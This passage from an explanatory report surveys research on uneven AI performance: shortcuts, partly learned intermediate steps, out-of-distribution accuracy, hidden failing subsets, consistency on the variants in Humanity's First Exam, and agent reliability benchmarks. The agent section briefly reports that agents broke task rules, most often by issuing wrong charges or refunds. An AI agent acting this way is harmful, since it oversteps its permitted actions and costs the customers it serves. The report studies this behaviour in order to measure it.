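Training the network on the intermediate step too, an obvious fix, made its predictions worse. Tsiokos added a second output that had to state the five totals, and it got all five right on 79% to 84% of boards, but the predictions misread 473, 648 and 815 boards. On most of those misread boards, the stated totals put slot 1 in the correct category, but the part of the network that made the prediction had no connection to the output that stated them.

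Tsiokos then trained such networks again, with and without that connection, and compared them with networks that received the exact totals.

| Network | Boards misread in each of three runs | Runs that met every accuracy criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the prediction only | 58, 328, 87 | 0 |
| Also trained on the totals, not connected | 331, 725, 637 | 0 |
| Also trained on the totals, connected | 117, 43, 39 | 0 |
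| Exact totals supplied as plain numbers | 317, 121, 10 | 0 |
| Exact totals supplied with a separate input for each value | 0, 0, 2 | 1 |

Connecting the two parts undid most of the harm, but the result was not clearly better than leaving the totals out of training. Exact totals nearly eliminated the misreadings, but only when they were in a convenient form. With plain numbers, the network has to find the boundary between 12 and 13, which may be why it did worse, though Tsiokos didn't test that explanation. Even with exact totals in the convenient form, most networks failed at least one of the accuracy criteria.

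Intermediate skills were also easy to lose. Tsiokos took networks that could add perfectly and continued training them on the prediction alone. After one update, they got all five totals right on 13, 2 and 11 boards out of 128. Keeping the totals in training prevented nearly all of this loss.

Networks in the connection and input-format comparisons had the same training data, so thin coverage can't explain the differences between them. Random outcomes during training explain some of the errors. When Tsiokos trained prediction-only networks on the exact probabilities instead of on boards drawn at random, one run misread only 2 boards and another only 1, but the third misread 149, up from 87. Tsiokos closely examined 42 failures on constructed sequences, and 19 of them remain unexplained.

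Anyone who knew the cutoffs in this game could predict where most of the misread boards would be. Nobody has a list of the intermediate steps a large language model needs, so its equivalent weak spots are much harder to locate.

### What more data or larger models would fix

Adding more random boards would be an impractical way to repair the 15-puzzle model, because Bhatia would need about three billion of them to get 1,000 that are within 20 moves of the solution. Starting from a solved board and making a few random moves would produce 1,000 such boards almost immediately. Thin coverage in the training data should be the easiest cause of weak regions to remove, provided that someone knows what is missing.

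Shortcuts also may not disappear with more data or a larger network. More photographs from the same clinics would contain the same ink, and a larger network could learn to use it just as easily. Adding photographs of cancers without ink and harmless moles with it would make ink a less useful clue.

When rewards are uneven, the kind of data a developer adds also matters. Yin and colleagues compared their models with General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions. It scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as their mathematics-trained model. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 chat prompts, with proportionally more training, raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.8% to 61.2%.

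Scale seems to partly reduce underspecification. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the next-word predictions of language models trained with different seeds disagreed. Late in training, larger models came back into agreement, and the larger they were, the faster they did so. The smaller models never did. Models agreed sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones.

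*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition and tested on numbers of unfamiliar lengths. Depending on the random seed, each run either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and the share that succeeded shifted gradually as the models grew. If 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next, the typical run goes from failure to success even though the success rate has risen by only ten percentage points. A developer who trains one model of each size could easily mistake this gradual change for a sudden breakthrough, and the larger model could still fail by chance.

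There is less reason to expect more data or scale to fix partly learned intermediate steps. Tsiokos added more boards at the cutoffs, but this didn't reliably reduce the misreadings. Adding long neutral sequences to the training data seemed to help, but none of the nine prediction-only networks trained that way met all the criteria. Multiplying large numbers poses a similar problem, because a model has to keep partial products until it can add them. According to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a research team used standard training on models with 2 to 12 layers, and all of them failed.

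## How well familiar-condition scores predict results in new conditions

A large drop in accuracy under new conditions can still be predictable if it is similar from one system to the next. Suppose five skin-check apps are each right about 90% of clinic photographs. If all five are right about 70% of home photographs, a company can expect much the same from a sixth app that scores 90% in the clinic. If the five score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at home, the average drop is still 20 points, but the sixth app could score anywhere in that range. Even a drop that is small on average is hard to predict when it varies between systems.

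### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence that gaps are regular comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from old statistical methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on new ones, and in many comparisons the points fell close to a straight line. The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in new-condition accuracy that the line accounts for.

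| Familiar images | New images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of thing | A second collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | A second collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
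| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a model for longer, giving it more familiar images or changing its settings generally moved it along the line, not off it.

The line is straightest after a *probit transform*, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this works. A classifier has to separate two clouds of points. New conditions multiply the distance between the clouds' centers by α and the clouds' width by γ, and also push the centers in some random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction has almost nothing to do with the one the classifier uses, so the push hardly matters. What remains is

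probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × probit(familiar accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, the formula gives these predictions:

| Familiar accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Better models on this line lose fewer points in new conditions, but their error rates rise by a larger factor. A customer used to one mistake in a hundred might see five. The line still supports the view that people can forecast gaps, because the customer could have known about this increase in advance.

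A model's height above the line is its *effective robustness*. If the line predicts that a model with 95% familiar accuracy will score 87.5% in new conditions, and it scores 90%, its effective robustness is 2.5 percentage points. This measure compares a model with others of the same familiar accuracy, so a model can lose a lot of accuracy in new conditions and still have positive effective robustness.

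Models trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between the two CIFAR-10 collections than the main line predicted. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the familiar collection. These models still did somewhat worse on the second collection, although people do about equally well on both.

To use the line, a company would test a few dozen existing models in both the familiar and the new condition, then predict the next model's score in the new condition from its score in the familiar one. This works only for conditions that someone has already tested, because fitting the line requires labeled examples from those conditions or some way of estimating accuracy without labels.

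### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model must spot tumors. Models that classified about 95% of images from familiar hospitals correctly scored anywhere from 50% to 95% at a new hospital, an example of underspecification. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Another exception was random noise added to CIFAR-10 photographs, where R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, as the theory predicts.

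A year later, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, showed that such exceptions were common. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on other image collections to get more than 31,000 networks, and tested these on 172 pairs of familiar and new datasets. They saw four patterns:

- Accuracy in familiar and new conditions rose together.
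- Networks with almost the same familiar accuracy had very different accuracy in new conditions.
- Every network did badly in new conditions, however well it did in familiar ones.
- There was no clear relationship.

Results are easy to forecast on a dataset where every network fails. They are harder to forecast on datasets where networks that scored equally well on the familiar test perform differently. These differences don't seem to arise because the familiar test was too easy to reveal which networks were better. If that were the cause, the same networks should have ranked highest on all the new datasets, but the order looked largely random.

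Accuracy in familiar conditions was still the best predictor of accuracy in new conditions among the measures that need only one dataset, though accuracy on a different new dataset was a better predictor. Wenzel and colleagues never found that higher accuracy in familiar conditions systematically came with lower accuracy in new ones, so they advised developers to keep maximizing accuracy in familiar conditions.

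Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that models with higher accuracy in familiar conditions sometimes have lower accuracy in new ones. They argued that earlier studies had missed this because of their choice of models. They took ten networks trained on the Camelyon17 tumor images and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The team also trained versions with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other, which produced a much wider range of models. Among these, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones and then fell.

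When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models with ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, the inverse relation disappeared, leaving a vertical streak like the one Wenzel and colleagues had seen. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations in four of the five other datasets they tested. A shortcut such as surgical ink could produce an inverse relation, because relying more on the ink raises a model's scores in the clinic and lowers them at home.

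Wenzel and colleagues compared finished networks, as a buyer would, while much of the pattern that Teney and colleagues found comes from how long training continues, which the developer decides. A developer who stops at the highest familiar score may have trained past the point that gives the best score in new conditions. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common this is. On the tumor images, other methods have beaten both Teney and colleagues' best familiar score and their best new-condition score, so the trade-off isn't a fixed limit.

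They also suggest, informally, that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Under mild shifts, models with higher familiar-condition scores would also score higher in the new conditions. Under larger shifts, models with similar familiar scores would get widely varying new scores, or the relation would be inverse. Under extreme shifts, all models would fail. If so, familiar scores are most informative when the shift is small.

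Testing under a mild shift doesn't settle what happens under a stronger one of the same type. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, added ten levels of noise to images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on the clean images and the least noisy ones, using more than 20 methods, and picked each method's best three networks at noise level 4. Here are four of the results for average accuracy:

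| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Large network, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

At level 4, the two groups of large networks score about the same. At level 6 they are more than 20 points apart, though the three networks with ordinary training also differ a lot from one another. Among the small networks, CAD is slightly ahead at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6. Li and colleagues think ordinary training favors small local details in the image, which predict the digit well until noise obscures them.

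Large-scale pretraining didn't remove the problem. CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge number of captioned images, adapted to many new tasks with excellent accuracy in familiar conditions. But even a mild shift in conditions could then hurt it more than it hurt networks trained from scratch, if that type of shift was rare in CLIP's pretraining.

### What an average can hide

Even when familiar-condition scores perfectly predict average accuracy in new conditions, they may not reveal failures on particular kinds of images, because each average covers thousands of new images. Suppose model A correctly reads 80% of familiar X-rays and model B 90%, and a new hospital tests both on 100 of its own. On 75 of these X-rays, A gets 60 right and B gets 57. On the other 25, A gets 10 right and B gets 20. B scores higher overall, 77 to 70, as its familiar score suggested, but it is less accurate on the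 group that includes three quarters of the patients.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to look for groups like those 75 patients. For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then chose a subset size, *S*, and searched for the subset on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with familiar accuracy. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimize

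correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ × (*S* − total weight)².

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strictly. A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together along a straight line, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Salaudeen and colleagues counted any correlation below −0.3 as an inverse relation. The table shows the largest subset they found for each dataset.

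| New conditions | New examples | Largest subset with an inverse relation | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 75% |
| Online comments, sorted by toxicity, about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 50% |
| Tumor images from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 40% |
| Objects in another photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
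| Tumor images from a second new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 25% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of new X-rays, which looks like an ordinary case of accuracy on the line, but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected X-rays. Models that did better overall tended to do worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity, or with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

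In MIT EECS's article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." Those percentages are the shares in the table. But a correlation of −0.3 is weak, and familiar accuracy then accounts for only about 9% of the variation between models. Even at −0.60, it accounts for 36%. The model with the highest familiar score will tend to do worse than average on these subsets, but it needn't come last. A correlation also doesn't measure how many points the better models lose. In the invented example, B is worse than A on 75 patients but makes only three more mistakes among them.

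### Does searching for bad subsets guarantee finding them?

Among 71,433 X-rays, weak models will, by chance, get some right that strong models get wrong. A program that collects those X-rays will produce an inverse relation even if the relation is due only to luck.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models that hadn't been used to choose it, because lucky guesses by one group of models shouldn't recur in another. Models with similar designs might still make the same lucky guesses, so the team repeated the test with whole architecture families used only for choosing subsets or only for testing them. This changed the strength of the correlation but not their conclusions. A correlation based only on the models' rank order gave similar results, so a few extreme models did not create the pattern.

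Random subsets of the examples kept the full set's strong positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect isn't just collecting difficult cases. This near-zero correlation also counts against mislabeled images as the explanation. Mislabeled images could create a negative correlation, because better models would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. But such images should be common among the examples most often marked wrong, so those subsets should have had a negative correlation too.

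The search doesn't always succeed. With the sketches, the correlation was already about zero for subsets containing 60% of the images and strongly positive for larger ones.

These checks make luck an unlikely explanation, but they use new models on the same images, so they don't test whether the pattern would hold for the hospital's next 10,000 patients. To act on the pattern, the hospital would also have to recognize the patients concerned, and the team's medical records help little with that. A label for less common conditions of the lung lining applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a difference far too small to sort patients by. When the team had AI models describe what set the selected sketches apart, the suggestions included both extreme close-ups and extreme wide-angle shots. Picking the images least like the training data didn't find these subsets either, and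 often gave a positive correlation. A hospital could therefore use OODSelect to discover a large problem that its average score doesn't show, and still not know which patients are affected.

The exception was models trained on both images and text, which the team used without any training on these datasets. Their familiar accuracy correlated positively with their accuracy on the selected examples, at 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Both sets of images were new to these models, or both may have been in their training data, so the comparison between familiar and new doesn't really apply.

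### Gradual and sudden decline

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that AI performance declines gradually outside familiar conditions, rather than breaking at some boundary, as people often mean when they call AI brittle. The paper also disputes that AI works well in familiar conditions. Even there, the best image classifiers of the time made more than one error in a hundred, while a system that processed ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even the lowest aviation safety level, one failure per thousand hours.

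Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering parts of the image, each at ten strengths, and tested five standard networks on them. As blur increased, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line, then leveled off well above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. Accuracy fell more suddenly under some of the other alterations, and how it changed with brightening and darkening depended on the network.

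Lohn also compared published results for people and for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer. The recognizer got 5% of words wrong in clear audiobook readings, 23% with Indian accents and 43% in one set of noisy recordings. People got 6%, 22% and 31% wrong. The recognizer got worse without failing completely, but the three sets of recordings don't vary along a single scale, so the results can't show whether performance declines smoothly between them.

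An average can also fall smoothly when the individual failures are sudden. Suppose each of 1,000 photographs has its own noise level at which a network switches from right to wrong, and these levels are spread evenly over ten steps. Accuracy then falls by ten percentage points per step, although the switch is abrupt for each photograph. This gradual decline would give plenty of warning to an engineer tracking the average, but none to someone with only one photograph.

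Later work found gradual decline in some settings and sudden decline in others. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that predictions got worse on all the tasks it considers as inputs moved further from the training data. But *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that changed inputs don't always reduce performance. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), the same type of model declined in both ways. Its error rose steadily from 0.23 to 0.79 as the values it had to predict grew to ten times their usual scale. When the inputs spread beyond their training range instead, the error reached 0.77 with only a threefold change, then stayed close to the error from always answering zero.

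The noisy digits are an intermediate case. For the large networks with ordinary training, accuracy fell by 13 points from level 4 to level 5 and by 29 points from level 5 to level 6. Someone who tested only up to level 5 and assumed a steady decline would have expected about 71% accuracy at level 6, but the actual figure was 55%.

A gradual decline in performance reduces hazard only if someone notices it in time. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) generated images with shifts of increasing strength and found that networks' performance fell consistently, even when people could barely see any difference. A user who judges by eye whether conditions have changed could miss this decline.

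### Tests on language models

For language models, the closest equivalent of the line uses *loss* instead of accuracy. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text, so lower is better. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses on general text and on question-answering tests, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models from various stages of training. The two losses followed a regular curve:

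test loss ≈ *K* × (general loss − *E*₁)^κ + *E*₂,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses that models with that training data can reach, and *K* and κ are constants fitted to the results. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, its training settings or even its basic architecture made little difference. Two models with the same training data and the same general loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that familiar loss predicted performance on unfamiliar data better than measurements of the models' internal geometry did.

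This regularity is more useful to developers than to customers, who rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on and so can't tell which curve it follows. Low loss also doesn't guarantee correct answers. One family of models followed the curve closely on a set of difficult science questions but never beat random guessing. Because the curve describes averages over whole tests, it could also hide the kind of subset that OODSelect finds.

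Developers often check a language model on one unfamiliar test and hope that the result holds for others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether it does, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on seven other datasets for the same task at many points during training. Scores on different tests often rise together because the model is getting better overall, so the team predicted each new-condition score from the familiar score and looked only at the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They then checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one new test also did so on another.

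After accounting for the familiar score, better results on one new test sometimes went with better results on another and sometimes with worse ones. The same two tests could have a positive relationship in one model and a negative one in another, with no clear trend by model size or training data. One model scored 96% on its familiar test and 86% on one new test, but only 50% on another, the score expected from guessing. The study covers one task and models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Within those limits, a good result in one new condition adds little to what the familiar score already predicts about results in another.

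Seven datasets built by researchers may not resemble what users type. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They trained 81 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from particular months, groups of users or places. Each model then answered prompts from a different month, group or place, and a language model judged whether its answer was better than one from a model whose training data included such prompts.

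The models without matching data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the new prompts came from a different group of users. On prompts from later months, they lost more often as time passed and the prompts changed more, which suggests a company could forecast some of the decline by tracking how its users' prompts change. The 73% measures how often these models lost, not how much worse their answers were, although Seegmiller and Preum describe it as a large drop in performance. A model that gave slightly worse answers every time would lose 100% of its comparisons, so these figures are much better evidence that matching data helps than of how much the mismatch hurts.

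## How uneven current models are, and whether the gap is closing

The newest language models make far fewer mistakes on short, simple questions than models released only months earlier. Agents that use tools to carry out longer tasks seem to have improved less. A detailed study of these agents found that their reliability rose only slightly over two years, but the study ended in mid-2026 and doesn't cover the newest models.

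### The jaggedness index

Calculating the jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose begins with putting every test on the same scale, by comparing the model's score with people's:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

A *z* of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human average. Values above 3 count as 3 and values below −3 count as −3, so that one enormously superhuman skill can't dominate the result. The index *J* is the standard deviation of the *N* values of *z* around their own average, *z̄*:

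*J* = √( Σ(*z* − *z̄*)² / *N* ).

Morris and colleagues give an example using two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, who average 6.24 points out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2025 | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 | *z* | Average *z* | Index |
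|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the newer model is both more capable and more even, but two tests are very little evidence. With only two values, the index is half the distance between them, and a third test could raise or lower it. Both tests also have a maximum score. A model with perfect marks would have a *z* of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, for an index of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the maximum in mathematics, so any real progress on the puzzles was almost bound to lower the index.

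The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. Students who take the AIME are unusually good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would make their indices 2.01 and 1.26.

The cap can reverse a trend. Suppose a model's best skill goes from 3 to 6 standard deviations above people, and its worst from 0 to 1. The index then falls from 1.5 to 1.0 with the cap, but rises from 1.5 to 2.5 without it. The index also counts every task equally, like the benchmarks that Gans criticizes.

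Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method, and leave measuring real profiles to later research. They expect jaggedness to last, but acknowledge that it may be temporary if advanced systems learn to fix their own weaknesses.

### How Humanity's First Exam works

Kelly and colleagues, also at Google, measured unevenness across conditions on a much larger scale. The 544 questions of Humanity's First Exam form 136 families, each with four closely related questions. The team built them in five steps:

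1. They wrote simple questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a wrong answer look absurd. That left 321 questions.
2. They wrote four variants of each question, and every variant had to defeat at least one of seven models. That left 315 families of five.
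3. Four people answered each original question without tools. The team kept the 251 families whose original at least three of them got right.
4. An audit for ambiguous wording, faulty answer keys and similar problems removed another 115 families.
5. The team dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families.

Each of 18 models then answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues use two measures to turn those six answers into a ceiling and a floor. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries is correct, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* are. If *c* of *n* recorded tries were correct, then

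pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose a model answers a question correctly five times out of six. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries. All 15 include a correct answer, so pass@4 is 1. Only five of them avoid the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 1/3.

For a whole family, the floor is the chance that all sixteen tries succeed, four on each of four questions, and the ceiling is the chance that at least one does. The floor is the product of the four questions' pass^4 values, so a single mistake in the family's 24 recorded tries lowers it from 100% to 33%.

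| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
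| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences between models on a single try become large when all sixteen tries must succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and 29.4 points on all sixteen.

Every model's family ceiling is between 98.5% and 100%. The distance from ceiling to floor, which Kelly and colleagues call the Family Reliability Gap, ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They conclude that leading models can do these tasks but don't do them consistently.

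That conclusion needs some care because the ceiling is very generous. Suppose a model always answers three questions in a family correctly and always gets the fourth wrong. Its ceiling for the family is 100% and its floor is 0%, even though its result on each question never varies. On average, about half of the floor's shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, like the fourth one here, and the other half comes from questions it got right only some of the time.

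The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, almost always gets the same result when it tries a question again. The share of questions it gets right at least once in four tries is only 0.4 points higher than the share it gets right every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference is 31 points. If GPT-6.2 Astra has failed a question once, it is therefore fairly certain to fail it again.

### Failures on similar questions

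A model's failure on one question does little to predict whether it will fail the others in the same family. If failures on the four questions were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's floor would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual floor is 80.5%, and across the top 12 models the actual floors are 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than independence would give. When one of these models made a mistake in a family, it usually missed only one of the four questions.

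A company that tests one wording of a task can't assume the result holds for another. Other models' failures are a better guide to which wordings will cause errors. In one family of four variants of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models answered it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. In families where at least three models failed, the worst variant accounted for an average of 61% of the failures, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had landed on a random variant.

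Different models' errors are related, so when predicting failures, a question that one model gets wrong is worth trying on another. For the same reason, a second model asked to check the first will catch fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were unrelated.

### What extra reasoning fixes

Most leading models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and customers can choose how much. More reasoning hardly changes the ceiling but often raises the floor. Claude Sonnet 5.5's floor rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its highest setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon's rose from 63.1% to 80.5%.

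Nearly all of the benefit of extra reasoning is in tasks with words and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's floor rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures. Across the 18 models, extra reasoning raised the floor for counting objects by an average of 1.9 points. A language model that classified the wrong answers estimated that misread images caused about 73% of them, so extra reasoning does little to reduce the largest source of failures.

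A little reasoning can bring most of the improvement that more reasoning would. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting.

### What the exam can't measure

Some model had already failed each question before it was included, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. They also don't show that models are less reliable than people, because nobody tested people on the variants. The human accuracy of 90.8% comes from testers who answered each original question only once. If someone with that accuracy made mistakes at random, they would get through sixteen tries without an error only about 21% of the time. The human figure is probably a little too high, since the team used the same answers to decide which questions to keep. People and models also tend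 to find different kinds of question difficult.

A Gemini model graded all the answers, and an audit with a Claude model flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. Many of the pictures also came from Gemini, although OpenAI's models scored best on questions with pictures.

### Agents over 24 months

Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent may take dozens of steps, and one basic mistake can ruin all the work that follows. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service requests, such as refunds and booking changes.

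Each agent tried every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as the format of the data tools returned. They summarized the results with twelve measures in four groups.

| Dimension | Measures | Trend over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions and similar cost on each run | Little improvement, and outcomes still vary a lot |
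| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, formats change or the instructions have new wording | Near the maximum for tools and formats, modest gains for wording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines them | Better calibration, mixed results for discrimination |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule, and severity when an agent breaks one | Clearly fewer violations |

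Accuracy rose steadily over the period. Overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster.

Most agents recovered well when a tool stopped working, yet oddly, some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Rewording may matter more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a request can lead an agent to run a different web search, than on τ-bench, which allows only a narrow range of actions.

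The fall in rule violations is the most encouraging of these results for the hazard of deployment. Most of the remaining violations were low or moderate in severity, and the most common kind on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. A few severe violations could still do more harm than all the others combined.

### Reading the overall reliability score

Two features of the scoring make the small overall rise hard to interpret. One is the formula for consistent outcomes. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its tries at a task, its consistency on that task is

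(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that fails a task all five times gets a consistency score of 1, the same as an agent that succeeds all five times. If the next version of the failing agent succeeds four times out of five, its consistency drops to 0.36, even though it has become much more useful. This scoring makes sense for predictability, because people can plan around a task that an agent always fails. But a flat consistency score may hide a lot of progress from never succeeding to usually succeeding.

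The Brier score, by contrast, can favor a more accurate agent even when that agent is no better at judging when it will succeed. The score is the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, and another is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated and neither can tell its successes from its failures, but the first gets 0.91 and the second 0.76.

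*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that, across the language models tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a separate measure of calibration error. The predictability part of the reliability score should therefore rise whenever accuracy does. The separate calibration results are more informative, and they did improve.

On GAIA, newer agents estimate their overall success rate more accurately, but their discrimination, meaning their ability to pick out the tasks they got wrong, hasn't clearly improved.

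Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they ran each model with only one set of supporting software per benchmark. They used a language model to judge rule violations. The team also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where it could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and consistency isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that always produces the same ideas isn't very useful.

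The τ-bench results also come from only 26 of the original 50 tasks. The team left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. This improved the predictability scores of nearly all the agents, because a faulty answer key makes a confident and correct agent look overconfident.

### Does robustness come with general capability?

Unevenness is less worrying if models become robust simply by becoming more capable, since developers are already working hard on capability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is certain only at perfect accuracy, because an agent that never fails can't fail inconsistently. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In studies from 2024, whether more capable models were more robust depended on whether anyone was actively trying to make them fail.

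Ren and colleagues combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, and checked how closely scores on various safety tests correlated with it. The table shows some of the rank correlations. For the two image tests, they used ImageNet accuracy instead of the capability score.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
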